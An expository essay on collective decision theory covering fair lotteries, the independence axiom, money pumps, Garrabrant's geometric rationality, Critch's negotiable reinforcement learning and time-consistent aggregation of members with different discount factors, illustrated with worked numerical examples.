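A committee can rank every pair of gambles and still not be an expected utility maximiser, because it may break the independence axiom. One motive for breaking it is fairness. Under Harsanyi's theorem, a group that satisfies the axioms maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that such a group never has a positive reason to hold a fair lottery. Suppose two people want something that only one of them can have. With equal weights, giving it to either person outright scores 1 + 0 = 1, and tossing a coin scores 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. With unequal weights, the coin's score is halfway between the scores of the two outright gifts, so it can't beat both. Diamond thought the group should prefer the coin because it gives each person a chance. He accepted independence for individuals,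 who may care only about the final outcome, but not for societies, which also care about how that outcome is chosen.

The best-known version of the case is in Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. Benjamin loses the toss, reminds her of this preference and asks her to toss again. She tells him he has had his chance.

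### A committee that multiplies

A committee has the mother's preferences if it maximises the product of its members' expected utilities. Let Abigail and Benjamin be the members, and let the treat be worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. Giving the treat to either of them for certain scores 1 × 0 = 0, while tossing the coin scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If Abigail's chance of getting the treat is p, the score is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 1/2.

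The committee's preference for a coin toss violates independence. The committee is indifferent between giving the treat to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, so independence requires it to remain indifferent when each option is mixed 50–50 with giving the treat to Abigail. The first mixture still gives Abigail the treat for certain, but the second is the coin toss, which the committee prefers.

If the loser gets a consolation prize, the broken tie becomes an outright reversal. Suppose the prize is a biscuit worth 0.1 to Abigail and 0.2 to Benjamin.

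| Option | Abigail expects | Benjamin expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat to Abigail | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Treat to Benjamin | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Coin toss | 0.55 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Coin toss, with a fee of 0.05 each | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.275 |

The committee would rather give the treat to Abigail than to Benjamin, but it prefers a fair lottery between the two to giving it to Abigail for certain.

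### Two pumps

Take the treat without the biscuit, and suppose the coin favours Abigail. If the committee now judges its options afresh, giving her the treat scores 0 and another toss scores more, so it will give up some of the treat to toss again. Suppose each extra toss uses up a tenth of what is left. The second toss then scores 0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.2. Whoever wins it, the committee faces the same choice and will toss a third time. After 20 extra tosses only 12% of the treat remains, and an even chance of getting it is worth about 0.06 to each member, compared with 0.5 at the start. Foresight doesn't help, because even if the committee knows that it will use every toss on offer, at each step stopping scores 0 and going on scores more.

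The biscuit version allows a forcing pump with a single payment. The committee starts with a free coin toss. A trader announces that, if Benjamin wins, he will offer to switch the treat to Abigail. The committee would accept, because 0.2 beats 0.1, so it foresees that Abigail will get the treat however the coin lands. The trader then offers to go away for a fee of 0.05 from each member. The committee pays, because keeping the toss is worth 0.275 after the fee, while a certain treat for Abigail is worth 0.2. It could have had the same toss for free by refusing every offer. This pump does not assume that preferences are complete or transitive, unlike the pumps for stronger versions of independence, which also forbid broken ties.

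Both pumps work only if the committee acts on its joint score. If each member has a veto after the coin lands, Abigail won't put a treat she has just won into another lottery, and Benjamin won't let the trader give his treat to Abigail. The members can then agree to one toss without paying anything to the trader.

### Hammond's argument for independence

A committee that honours the first toss lets the past affect its choice. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, argued that rational agents don't do this, and derived independence from the way they should behave in decision trees. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, restates the three premises:

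- **Unrestricted domain:** the agent has a rule for every finite decision tree, with any of the possible consequences at the ends of its branches.
- **Consistency in subtrees:** at each point, the rule permits the same choices as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- **Consequentialism:** if two trees make the same lotteries over consequences available, the rule permits the same lotteries in both, whatever shape the trees have.

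Independence follows in four steps:

1. In one tree, a chance event leads either to a choice between X and Y or to Z.
2. By consistency, the agent chooses between X and Y as it would if nothing else were involved.
3. A second tree offers a direct choice between two lotteries, X mixed with Z and Y mixed with Z. The same lotteries are available in both trees, so by consequentialism the results must match.
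4. So mixing Z into both options can't change their order.

The treat example fits this pattern. In one tree, Abigail gets the treat if a coin lands tails, and the committee decides who gets it if the coin lands heads. The committee's plan amounts to either giving Abigail the treat for certain or holding a fair lottery. If it could choose directly between those two, it would choose only the lottery. But if it judges afresh after heads, it is indifferent between the children and may give Abigail the treat, which violates consequentialism. If it insists on Benjamin after heads, it violates consistency, because it would be indifferent if that were the only choice it faced. Later writers often use "consequentialism" to mean the requirement to ignore the past, which is closer to what Hammond calls consistency.

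Hammond's premises also imply complete and transitive preferences, which would seem to rule out preferential gaps, and adding continuity gives expected utility. In *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, a forum post about the theorem, Grilo (2026) agrees with a reader that the theorem shows only how an observer can represent behaviour. When the rule permits both of two options, the theorem treats them as tied, although an agent that found them incomparable would act the same way. Small improvements to one option can reveal the difference, which a single choice does not. An agent whose gaps persist after such improvements must violate one of the premises. Petersen's rule violates consistency, because it depends on which options the agent has already turned down.

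### Three escapes and what they cost

Machina denies consistency. He holds that an agent that cares about risk in this way has already borne the risk of the branches that didn't come up, and that this risk is used up but still relevant. When the mother compares her options, she still counts the chance Benjamin had and lost, so she doesn't want to toss again.

McClennen's resolute choice also denies consistency. A resolute committee tosses the coin only once, as planned, but unlike Machina's mother, it may act against its present preferences.

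Both escapes need a starting point from which to count chances, and *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2021) shows how much that starting point matters. The paper studies moral theories that give extra weight to people with lower expected well-being, after each person's expectation has been calculated. The multiplying committee has the same structure, because maximising a product is the same as maximising a sum of logarithms. Suppose a coin decides which of two problems Alice and Bob will face.

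| Coin | Equal option (Alice, Bob) | Unequal option (Alice, Bob) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1, 1 | 1.7, 0.5 |
| Tails | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.7 |

After the toss, the equal option scores 1 and the unequal one 0.85, so a committee that judges the options afresh at that point always takes the equal one. If it always took the unequal option instead, each member's expected payoff before the toss would be 1.1. Judging afresh therefore lowers both members' expected payoffs, even though nobody charges the committee a fee.

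A resolute committee plans from before the toss and takes the unequal option. Gustafsson objects that the choice of starting point is arbitrary. If Alice decides after heads and Bob after tails, and each counts only from their own first decision, they are back to expecting 1 each. Counting from the beginning of time would fix this, but people who might never have existed may have no well-defined expectations at that point. Gustafsson also objects that a resolute committee abandons the theory's purpose, which was to favour whoever is worse off. After heads, it knowingly leaves Bob with 0.5 so that Alice can have 1.7.

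The arbitrariness matters less for a committee than for a moral theory, because the moment when the committee's members agreed to act together is a natural starting point. The second objection still applies, and Bob will find it compelling once the coin lands heads.

The remaining option is to describe the outcomes more finely. If "Abigail gets the treat after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat", the mother can value it more highly and maximise expected utility. A second toss would add nothing, so she won't pay for it. Hammond recommends counting anything that ought to affect a decision as part of its consequences. He admits that this can turn consequentialism into a tautology, and would rather argue about which consequences to include. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* points out that even someone who cares what another person would have done in a situation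 that never arose counts as a consequentialist, if we add those unperformed actions to the consequences.

The new outcomes are also hard to reconcile with an unrestricted domain, because "after a fair toss" can't describe the end of a branch that contains no toss. The method also works better for the mother than for the committee. If the children care only about the treat, giving it to Abigail yields a utility of 1 for her and 0 for Benjamin, whether or not there was a toss. Both children are then indifferent between the two outcomes, and a committee that isn't indifferent violates Pareto indifference, one of the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. Such a committee can satisfy every condition only if its members themselves value fairness.

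### Garrabrant's geometric rationality

In *Geometric Rationality*, Scott Garrabrant (2022) rejects the independence axiom and argues that a mind may treat its own parts as fairly as a couple treats its members. In his model, each part has a utility function with values between 0 and 1, and the agent ranks lotteries by the geometric mean of the parts' expected utilities. With two equally important parts, this gives the same ranking as the product of their expected utilities. An agent with only one part is an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

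The method is closely related to Nash bargaining. In 1950 John Nash proposed that two bargainers should maximise the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. Multiplying one bargainer's utilities by ten would make every product ten times larger and leave the choice unchanged, so the rule doesn't need a common unit of utility, only a zero point for each bargainer.

It also settles the chance q that David's waiver would hold. When David had to give way three times as often as John, they still had to choose q from between 1/6 and 2/3. David gains 0.5 − 0.75q from the contract and John gains 1.5q − 0.25. The product of their gains is highest when q is 5/12, the midpoint of that range.

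Garrabrant's main example is a couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta, Bob prefers Boston, and Bob has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like best of all. These utilities fit the story:

| Plan | Alice expects | Bob expects | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| Boston | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.378 |
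| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.36 |

The couple would choose Boston if there were no California offer, but with the offer, Atlanta becomes their second choice because Bob already expects to do so well. Garrabrant argues that if the offer falls through, they won't pay a trader a penny to switch to Boston, because they still count the chance Bob had. He calls them updateless, meaning that they follow the policy they would have chosen before learning the news. This goes further than keeping to a plan, since they will choose Atlanta even if they never discussed what to do without the offer.

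Several readers objected. One asked how the couple can be said to prefer Boston if they refuse to switch to it. Another argued that Bob should promise to compensate Alice, which would leave both better off than a fixed rule about cities. Garrabrant agreed that if members can transfer utility at a fixed rate, they should maximise the sum of their utilities, but he had chosen a decision too large for easy compensation.

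Another reader suggested recording in each outcome whether Bob got the offer, so that the couple could have an ordinary utility function. For this to work, the outcome would also have to record how likely the offer had been. With the utilities in the table, the couple's second choice is Atlanta only if the chance of an offer is above 1/7. At 10% it would be Boston, although the outcome would record "no offer" in both cases.

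Some critics deny that a couple has preferences at all. They see Nash bargaining as a rule for settling disputes and think only Harsanyi's weighted sum counts as a group's preference. Garrabrant replied by asking why Bob should count as having preferences if the couple doesn't, since Bob also has competing wants.

Economies may be an example of this pattern. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* borrows Garrabrant's observation that someone who cares greatly about an event may spend money preparing for it. If the event doesn't happen, that person has less wealth and, like Bob, has lost influence over a possibility that never came about. The economy then pursues different things than it would have if the event had never been possible.

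Another reader recalled an example about two AI systems that consider merging. One has the goal of turning at least 60% of the accessible universe into paperclips, and the other has the same goal for staples. A merged system that added their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed. If the chances of success were 49% and 51%, the system with the 49% chance would get nothing from merging, so it would refuse. One commenter proposed that both systems hand over their power, toss a coin they both trust, and build a successor that pursues only the winner's goal. The successor has a single utility function, so nobody can sell it another toss, and the loser no longer has the power to demand one.

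## How must the members' influence change when they differ in beliefs or patience?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that a committee's members agree on the probability of everything that matters to them. But business partners, for example, may disagree about whether a product will sell, and may also differ in how long they are willing to wait for a profit. An efficient plan for such a committee generally can't give the members fixed weights. It has to shift influence from one member to another as events unfold, at a rate that depends on their beliefs and patience.

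### Plans that each member judges by its own beliefs

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who agree on a policy for a machine before they switch it on. They might be a couple with a domestic robot or two nations with a powerful AI system. Critch and Russell restate the paper's result and call the parties principals. They worry that parties who can't agree on a shared system will build rival ones, and that nations might race to do so, leaving little time for safety.

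Each principal has a model of the machine's situation, which consists of:

- the states the world could be in, with a probability for each at the start
- the probability that each action will lead from one state to another
- the probability of each observation the machine could make in each state
- a utility for every complete sequence of states

The principals must agree on which actions and observations are possible and on how many steps the machine will take, but they can disagree about everything else. The machine's policy can depend on anything it has observed or done so far.

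Alice judges a policy by E_A(U_A), the utility she expects from it according to her own model, and Bob judges it by E_B(U_B), the utility he expects according to his. Critch calls a policy Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for both of them by these standards. This definition is slightly weaker than Critch and Russell's, because a policy can still qualify when another would be better for one principal and equally good for the other. Allowing such policies avoids the difficulty Critch and Russell have with zero weights.

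The machine can also choose between policies at random before it starts. The supporting-line argument from Harsanyi's setting therefore still works, although the two axes of the graph now show expectations based on different beliefs. For every Pareto-optimal policy, there are weights w_A and w_B for which it maximises

w_A E_A(U_A) + w_B E_B(U_B).

### Turning the weights into probabilities

This sum doesn't yet show how the machine should respond to what it sees. Critch works this out by inventing a problem for a single agent.

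1. Scale the weights so that they add up to 1. Before anything else happens, a hidden coin lands on "Alice" with probability w_A and on "Bob" with probability w_B. If it lands on "Alice", the world works as Alice believes and her utility function is the one that counts. If it lands on "Bob", the same goes for Bob's beliefs and utility function.
2. In this invented problem, the expected utility of any policy is w_A E_A(U_A) + w_B E_B(U_B), which is the sum that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises. So a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two principals exactly when, for some weights, it is the best policy for a single agent facing the invented problem. Critch and Russell call this the Mixture Lemma.
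3. The single agent never sees the coin, but its observations are evidence about how the coin landed. Let P_A(o) be the probability that Alice's model gave to the observations o, given the actions the machine took. By the standard rule for updating beliefs, the agent's new probability for "Alice" is proportional to w_A P_A(o), and its new probability for "Bob" is proportional to w_B P_B(o).
4. A single agent's best policy is also best from each later point that it might reach, given what it knows by then. So after observing o, the machine must choose the action that maximises

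w_A P_A(o) E_A(U_A | o) + w_B P_B(o) E_B(U_B | o),

where E_A(U_A | o) is the utility that Alice's model predicts after taking the observations into account.

The machine thus multiplies each principal's weight by the probability they gave to what it has observed. It judges what is good for Alice by her beliefs and what is good for Bob by his, so it never averages their predictions. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, P_A(o) and P_B(o) are always equal, so the ratio of the weights never changes and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

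### The cake

Critch's example is a robot that will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They know they disagree, and neither has changed their mind.

If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, Alice expects 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. Bob also expects 27, so they both prefer this plan to an even split.

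The theorem leads to the same plan if Alice and Bob start with equal weights. The table shows what happens when the robot sees a red cake.

| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weight | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability given to red | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Product | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| New weight, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With these new weights, giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 0.1 × 30 = 3. If the cake is green, the weights are swapped, so giving Bob the whole cake scores 27, splitting it still scores 20, and giving it to Alice scores 3.

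No fixed weights can produce this plan. Suppose Alice's weight is r whatever the colour. Giving her the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r). The robot gives every cake to Alice if r is above 2/3, gives every cake to Bob if r is below 1/3, and splits every cake if r is in between. At exactly 2/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Alice, so the robot could choose between them based on the colour. But Bob would never get more than half, so he could expect at most 20. At exactly 1/3, the same is true of Alice.

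The starting weights still matter, though many of them lead to the same bet. The robot gives red cakes to Alice and green cakes to Bob if Alice's starting weight is anywhere between 2/11 and 9/11. If she starts with 0.85, a green cake reduces her weight to 0.085/(0.085 + 0.135) ≈ 0.39, and she gets half the cake. She then expects 29 and Bob expects 18. If she starts above 18/19, she gets the whole cake whatever its colour.

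Before the cake arrives, Alice expects her weight to be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after the robot sees it, and Bob expects the same of his. Both therefore expect to gain influence, but at least one of them will end up with less than they expected. More observations can shift the weights drastically. If the robot saw three red cakes in a row, and both principals considered the colours independent, Alice's weight relative to Bob's would grow by a factor of 9³ = 729. A principal who assigned zero probability to something that then happens permanently loses all influence.

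### One agent that is unsure which world is real

The Mixture Lemma shows that shifting weights are compatible with the coherence argument's conclusion. A committee with an efficient policy acts as one expected utility maximiser that doesn't know whether it is in Alice's world or Bob's, and cares about the goals of whoever's world it is in. This agent has a single set of probabilities and a single utility function. Its plan already covers both colours of cake, so it has no reason to pay to change the plan once it sees which colour the cake is.

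An observer who recorded only who got the cake would have trouble inferring that utility function. The robot favours Alice in one case and Bob in the other because of a colour that neither cares about. The robot's current weights are a hidden state, like the distribution of wealth in Wentworth's financial market, where investors gain influence when their predictions come true.

The robot's probability for "Alice" starts out as a measure of how much Alice got in the negotiations. It isn't an opinion about the world in the ordinary sense, so a well-informed principal with a weak bargaining position might start with 0.01, and a badly informed one with a strong position might start with 0.99.

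Critch offers two ways to understand the shifting weights. One is that the machine settles bets. Suppose Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure that they won't. If they appear, Alice's weight relative to Bob's grows by a factor of 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. If they don't, Bob's grows relative to hers by a factor of 0.8/0.1 = 8. A policy is efficient only if there is no further bet that both would want to make and the machine could settle.

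Critch's other reading treats the hidden coin as a moral fact that the machine is trying to discover. Critch admits that the coin is a fiction and that it confuses what is with what ought to be. But many people feel that observing the world can answer moral questions, and Critch suggests that they may be compromising between several outlooks, each combining beliefs with values. For example, someone might be torn between an outlook that values retribution and predicts that harsh sentences reduce crime, and another that values mercy and predicts that they don't. If harsher sentences fail to reduce crime, an efficient compromise gives more weight to the second outlook, including the value it places on mercy. That person might feel they had learned that retribution was wrong, although crime figures are not evidence about the value of retribution. This is a conjecture about how people think, and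 the theorem doesn't depend on it.

### What the theorem leaves open

A policy that serves Alice and ignores Bob is Pareto-optimal, but Bob would never sign up to it. Critch therefore regards efficiency as only one requirement for an agreement and lists several others:

- **Fallbacks.** Each party has something it can get without a deal, and the agreed policy must give each of them at least that much.
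- **Ties.** The weights don't always single out one policy. When Alice's starting weight is exactly 9/11, for instance, the robot can either give a green cake to Bob or split it. Critch suggests adjusting the utilities very slightly so that only one policy comes out best.
- **Information.** The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen evidence that Alice hasn't, she should want to learn from him, and might give up some weight in exchange for the information.
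- **Measurement.** People can't write down their utility functions or all their probabilities, so a machine would have to learn them.
- **Honesty.** The parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs, their utilities or their fallbacks.
- **Copies and simulations.** The model draws a sharp line between the machine and the world. This is inappropriate if others can copy or simulate the machine, which could put it in situations like Newcomb's problem.

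Critch and Russell add that real principals usually stay around after building the agent. They may keep some control over it and may not be willing to uphold the contract once their bets are settled.

A party can gain under this rule by misreporting its beliefs, which is easy to miss. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2018), the conference that published a later paper on the theorem, thought that the rule eliminates cheating because the parties gain by supplying a model that predicts well. But suppose, in the cake example, that Alice and Bob have equal starting weights and Bob falsely reports that red and green are equally likely. After a red cake, Alice's weight is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64, just too low for her to get the whole cake, so the robot splits it. After a green cake, Bob's weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) ≈ 0.83 and he gets it all. By his real beliefs he expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, compared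 with 27 if he is honest. Alice's expectation falls from 27 to 18.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a simple agent of this kind and ran it in an adapted version of FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid towards a goal. On a slippery lake, each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to an unintended neighbouring square.

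The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed the lake was not slippery at all. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the lake was slippery. The agent always knew where it was, so it was uncertain only about which principal's model was correct. An approximate planning method computed what the agent should do for different positions and weights.

The researchers first put the agent on a lake that wasn't slippery. It set off towards goal 2, in the top right corner. Each successful move slightly favoured the first principal's beliefs, because the first principal had given it a probability of 1 and the second had given it 0.8. After eight successful moves, the first principal's relative weight had grown by a factor of (1/0.8)⁸ ≈ 6. By the ninth frame the agent had turned round and was heading for goal 1.

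On a slippery lake, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had given this failure zero probability, so that principal's weight immediately fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

The researchers also wanted to know when the losing principal would realize it was losing, since a principal who expects to get nothing may be tempted to end the cooperation. From each position along the two routes, they ran 100 simulations based on the losing principal's own model. On the lake that wasn't slippery, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, and then fell sharply. On the slippery lake, the first principal's expected reward collapsed after one move.

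These runs illustrate the theorem but don't test it, because the researchers programmed the agent to follow it. The NeurIPS reviewers pointed out that the grid had very few states and that the agent could see its position, whereas the theorem also covers agents that can't fully observe their situation. One objected to the name "reinforcement learning", since the agent calculated its policy from models it already had and didn't learn from rewards. Another doubted that people would insist on efficiency, because they often prefer a fair result to an efficient one that favours someone else. The simulations don't address this doubt, but they show that a losing principal may have good prospects for some time and then lose them within a few steps.

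### Patience works the same way

Economists describe a person's patience by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a benefit's utility for each period of delay. Suppose a committee's two members have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 and equal weights of 1/2. They must choose between a benefit worth 10 to each member now and one worth 14 to each next period.

- The benefit now scores 10.
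- The later benefit scores 14 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 14 × 0.7 = 9.8.

The committee takes the 10. Now suppose it faces the same choice one period in advance, so that the benefits arrive after one and two periods.

- The earlier benefit scores 10 × 0.7 = 7.
- The later benefit scores 14 × (0.5 × 0.5² + 0.5 × 0.9²) = 14 × 0.53 = 7.42.

The committee now plans to wait for the 14, but when the time comes it will change its mind and take the 10, even though the impatient member always prefers the 10 and the patient member always prefers the 14.

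A trader can exploit this. Suppose the committee already has the right to the 14, and the trader announces that next period he will offer the 10 in exchange. The committee foresees that it will accept, which by its present standards would lower its score from 7.42 to 7. It will therefore pay him a small fee today not to make the offer, although it could have kept the 14 for free by refusing it.

The committee can avoid the fee by multiplying each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period. After one period the weights are 0.25 and 0.45, or about 0.36 and 0.64 scaled to add to 1. Waiting then scores 14 × (0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.9) ≈ 10.6, so the committee still prefers it to the 10 and can refuse the trader's offer.

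Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, prove that a committee that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities can stay consistent only by shifting the weights in this way. Today's committee multiplies each member's utility from tomorrow onwards by the product of that member's weight and discount factor. Tomorrow's committee will rank the same plans in the same order only if its weights are in the same proportions as those products. After ten periods, the impatient member in this example has less than 0.3% of the total weight.

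The rules for beliefs and patience have the same form because discounting can be treated as a belief about whether the world will survive. Suppose each member discounts the future only because the world might end. The impatient member gives it a 50% chance of surviving each period, and the patient member gives it 90%. Each time the world survives a period, the patient member has predicted better, and the Critch-Russell theorem multiplies the impatient member's weight by 0.5 and the patient member's by 0.9, which are also their discount factors.

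That theorem also covers ordinary impatience, because it lets utility depend in any way on the whole history. If a member's utility is a discounted sum counted from the start, then after t periods the weight on that member's future benefits is proportional to

starting weight × probability given to the observations × (discount factor)ᵗ.

Differences in beliefs and patience can cancel out. If the impatient member has a discount factor of 0.5 and gives each period's news a probability of 0.9, while the patient member has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives the news a probability of 0.5, each member's weight is multiplied by 0.45 every period and their relative influence stays the same.

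### Why a compromise discount factor fails

If the committee avoids shifting weights by agreeing on one discount factor between those of its members, it can reject plans that all of them want, as Jackson and Yariv (2011) show in *Collective Dynamic Choice*. In one of their examples, one member has a discount factor of 0 and cares only about the present, another has a discount factor of 1 and cares about all periods equally, and the group uses the average of 1/2. A proposal would change the group's benefits by +1 in the first period, −6 in the second and +6 in the third. The first member gains 1, and the second gains 1 − 6 + 6 = 1. But the group values the change at 1 − 6/2 + 6/4 = −0.5 and rejects it.

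Jackson and Yariv prove in general that if members have different discount factors, any collective utility function that respects unanimous preferences and meets their definition of time consistency must follow a single member's discount factor. A weighted sum with fixed weights respects unanimity, but it biases the group towards the present, because the most patient member's discount factor dominates its comparisons between distant periods. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the group divides the utility of a benefit t periods away by 1 + t. Psychologists call this pattern hyperbolic discounting and have often found it in individuals. Jackson and Yariv suggest that individuals might show it because they, too, combine several motives that differ in patience.

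Voting doesn't help either. Suppose a third member with a discount factor of 1/2 joins the other two, and the three vote on the change above, a second change and no change.

| Change in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Value at discount factor 0 | Value at 1/2 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| +1, −6, +6 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |
| +2, −6, +3 | 2 | −0.25 | −1 |

A majority prefers the first change to none, a different majority prefers the second change to the first, and a third majority prefers no change to the second. These preferences are circular, like those of the committee that voted on the dean's contracts, even though the members now differ only in patience.

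Millner and Heal accept the mathematics of the impossibility result but dispute its description. They separate three properties that a group's preferences might have:

- **Time consistency:** what the group plans today for tomorrow is what it will want tomorrow.
- **Time invariance:** the group ranks future benefits in the same way whatever the date.
- **Stationarity:** the group's ranking of two plans today stays the same if it delays both by one period.

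Any two of stationarity, time consistency and time invariance imply the third. A group that takes account of different discount factors can't be stationary, so it must give up either consistency or invariance. Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency assumes invariance, which rules out weights that shift over time.

The same dispute affects the experimental evidence. In Jackson and Yariv (2014), *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, people made choices for groups whose members had different discount factors, which the experimenters created by paying members different amounts for tokens that stood for later periods. Three quarters of the people choosing showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time consistent by the experimenters' definition. But Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that each person made only one-off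 choices between complete plans. A test of consistency would give the group its first benefit and then ask the same person to choose again. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against stationarity, but it doesn't show that anyone would overturn their own plan. Millner and Heal also cite an analysis of household spending by Adams and colleagues, which rejects a single shared discount factor but finds considerable support for weights that shift in the way that keeps the group's choices consistent over time.

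### Should the first period decide everything?

Millner and Heal use a story about twins to defend shifting weights. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and on their 60th birthday they inherit a fortune, which a planner divides equally. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers. A planner who gives the twins equal weight at every date would now take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair. A planner whose weights shift with the twins' discount factors would leave Bertha's money alone. This shift is equivalent to giving the twins constant weights and counting everything they have enjoyed since the inheritance, so it doesn't have to mean that Ada matters less as she gets older.

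The argument is weaker when the members change. Millner and Heal imagine a country that must decide in each generation how much oil to extract. Later generations never agreed to the first generation's plan, and they will probably weigh their own members' opinions afresh. Millner and Heal think time invariance describes such a country better, but they don't claim it is the right standard for judging its choices.

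Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, studies the same conflict in machines with several objectives. Its main example is an agent that must choose between work and play every day. Play is worth 0.5 on the day and has a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 and has a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent adds the two values, its plans score as follows.

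| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table and plays again, so it ends up playing every day, the worst of the four plans. With shifting weights, play has weight 0.5 on the second day and work has weight 0.9. Working from then on scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, while playing for one more day first scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned.

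Designers usually let an agent's reward depend only on its current situation and action. Pitis proves that no such reward can combine objectives with different discount factors if the combination must also satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, dynamic consistency and Pareto indifference. Suppose an agent has two objectives, work with a discount factor of 0.9 and play with a discount factor of 0.5. If two plans are equally good for play but not for work, the agent's preference between them depends on work alone, so it must discount the difference at 0.9. If two plans are equally good for work but not for play, it must use 0.5, and it can't have both rates. The agent can solve this by remembering one extra number for each objective, which records how far that objective's weight has shifted. It doesn't need to remember its whole history.

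Pitis is less comfortable than Millner and Heal with what consistency implies. If the agent never departs from its first plan, it always acts on the preferences it had in the first period, even if its principals later change their minds. Pitis's compromise is historical discounting, in which the agent each period mixes the shifted weights from the past with new ones based on current preferences.

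In a numerical example, the agent's principals gradually go from wanting play every day to valuing it only as an occasional treat. The table shows how the agent behaves as the share of past weights in the mixture varies, and how good the result is by the standards of the first period.

| Share of past weights | What the agent does | Value by first-period standards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
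| 0.9 | Plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | Plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | Plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

With a share of 0.98, the principals lose only 0.002 by their original standards, and the agent still comes to pursue what they want later. The agent is no longer perfectly consistent, so a trader who knew its preferences might be able to exploit this, but because of discounting there is little value left to lose by the time its plans change.

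## Should a committee act on its members' conflicting beliefs?

Disagreement about the facts can cost a committee money even when its members want the same thing. Suppose a cake will be either red or green, and Alice is 90% sure it will be red while Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A bookmaker sells Alice a ticket for 80 cents that pays $1 if the cake is red, and sells Bob one for 80 cents that pays $1 if it is green. Each expects to gain 90 − 80 = 10 cents. But together they have paid $1.60 for tickets that will return $1, so the bookmaker makes 60 cents whichever colour the cake is.

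Alice and Bob would do better to bet with each other. If each puts 50 cents in a pot and the winner takes the dollar, each expects to gain 90 − 50 = 40 cents. Whichever colour the cake is, each ends up 30 cents better off than with the tickets.

A small bet with each other won't stop Alice and Bob from wanting the bookmaker's tickets too. For that, they have to raise the stakes until neither would pay his price. Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice as much money. At even odds, each then wants to bet $40, which leaves Alice with $90 if the cake is red and $10 if it is green, and Bob with the reverse. Alice still thinks red is nine times as likely as green, but an extra dollar would be worth only a ninth as much to her if the cake is red as if it is green. She will therefore pay at most 50 cents for a ticket on red, and Bob will pay at most 50 cents for one on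 green.

It is hard to say whose beliefs should determine whether the bookmaker exploited the pair. Alice thinks that she made a good purchase and Bob made a bad one, and Bob thinks the opposite. One of them will end up 20 cents richer. Their total wealth falls by 60 cents whoever is right, but neither was trying to maximise the total. If they shared a purse, each would have vetoed the other's ticket. The clearest reason to call the tickets a mistake is that the pot was available, and both can see that it was better even though they disagree about the cake.

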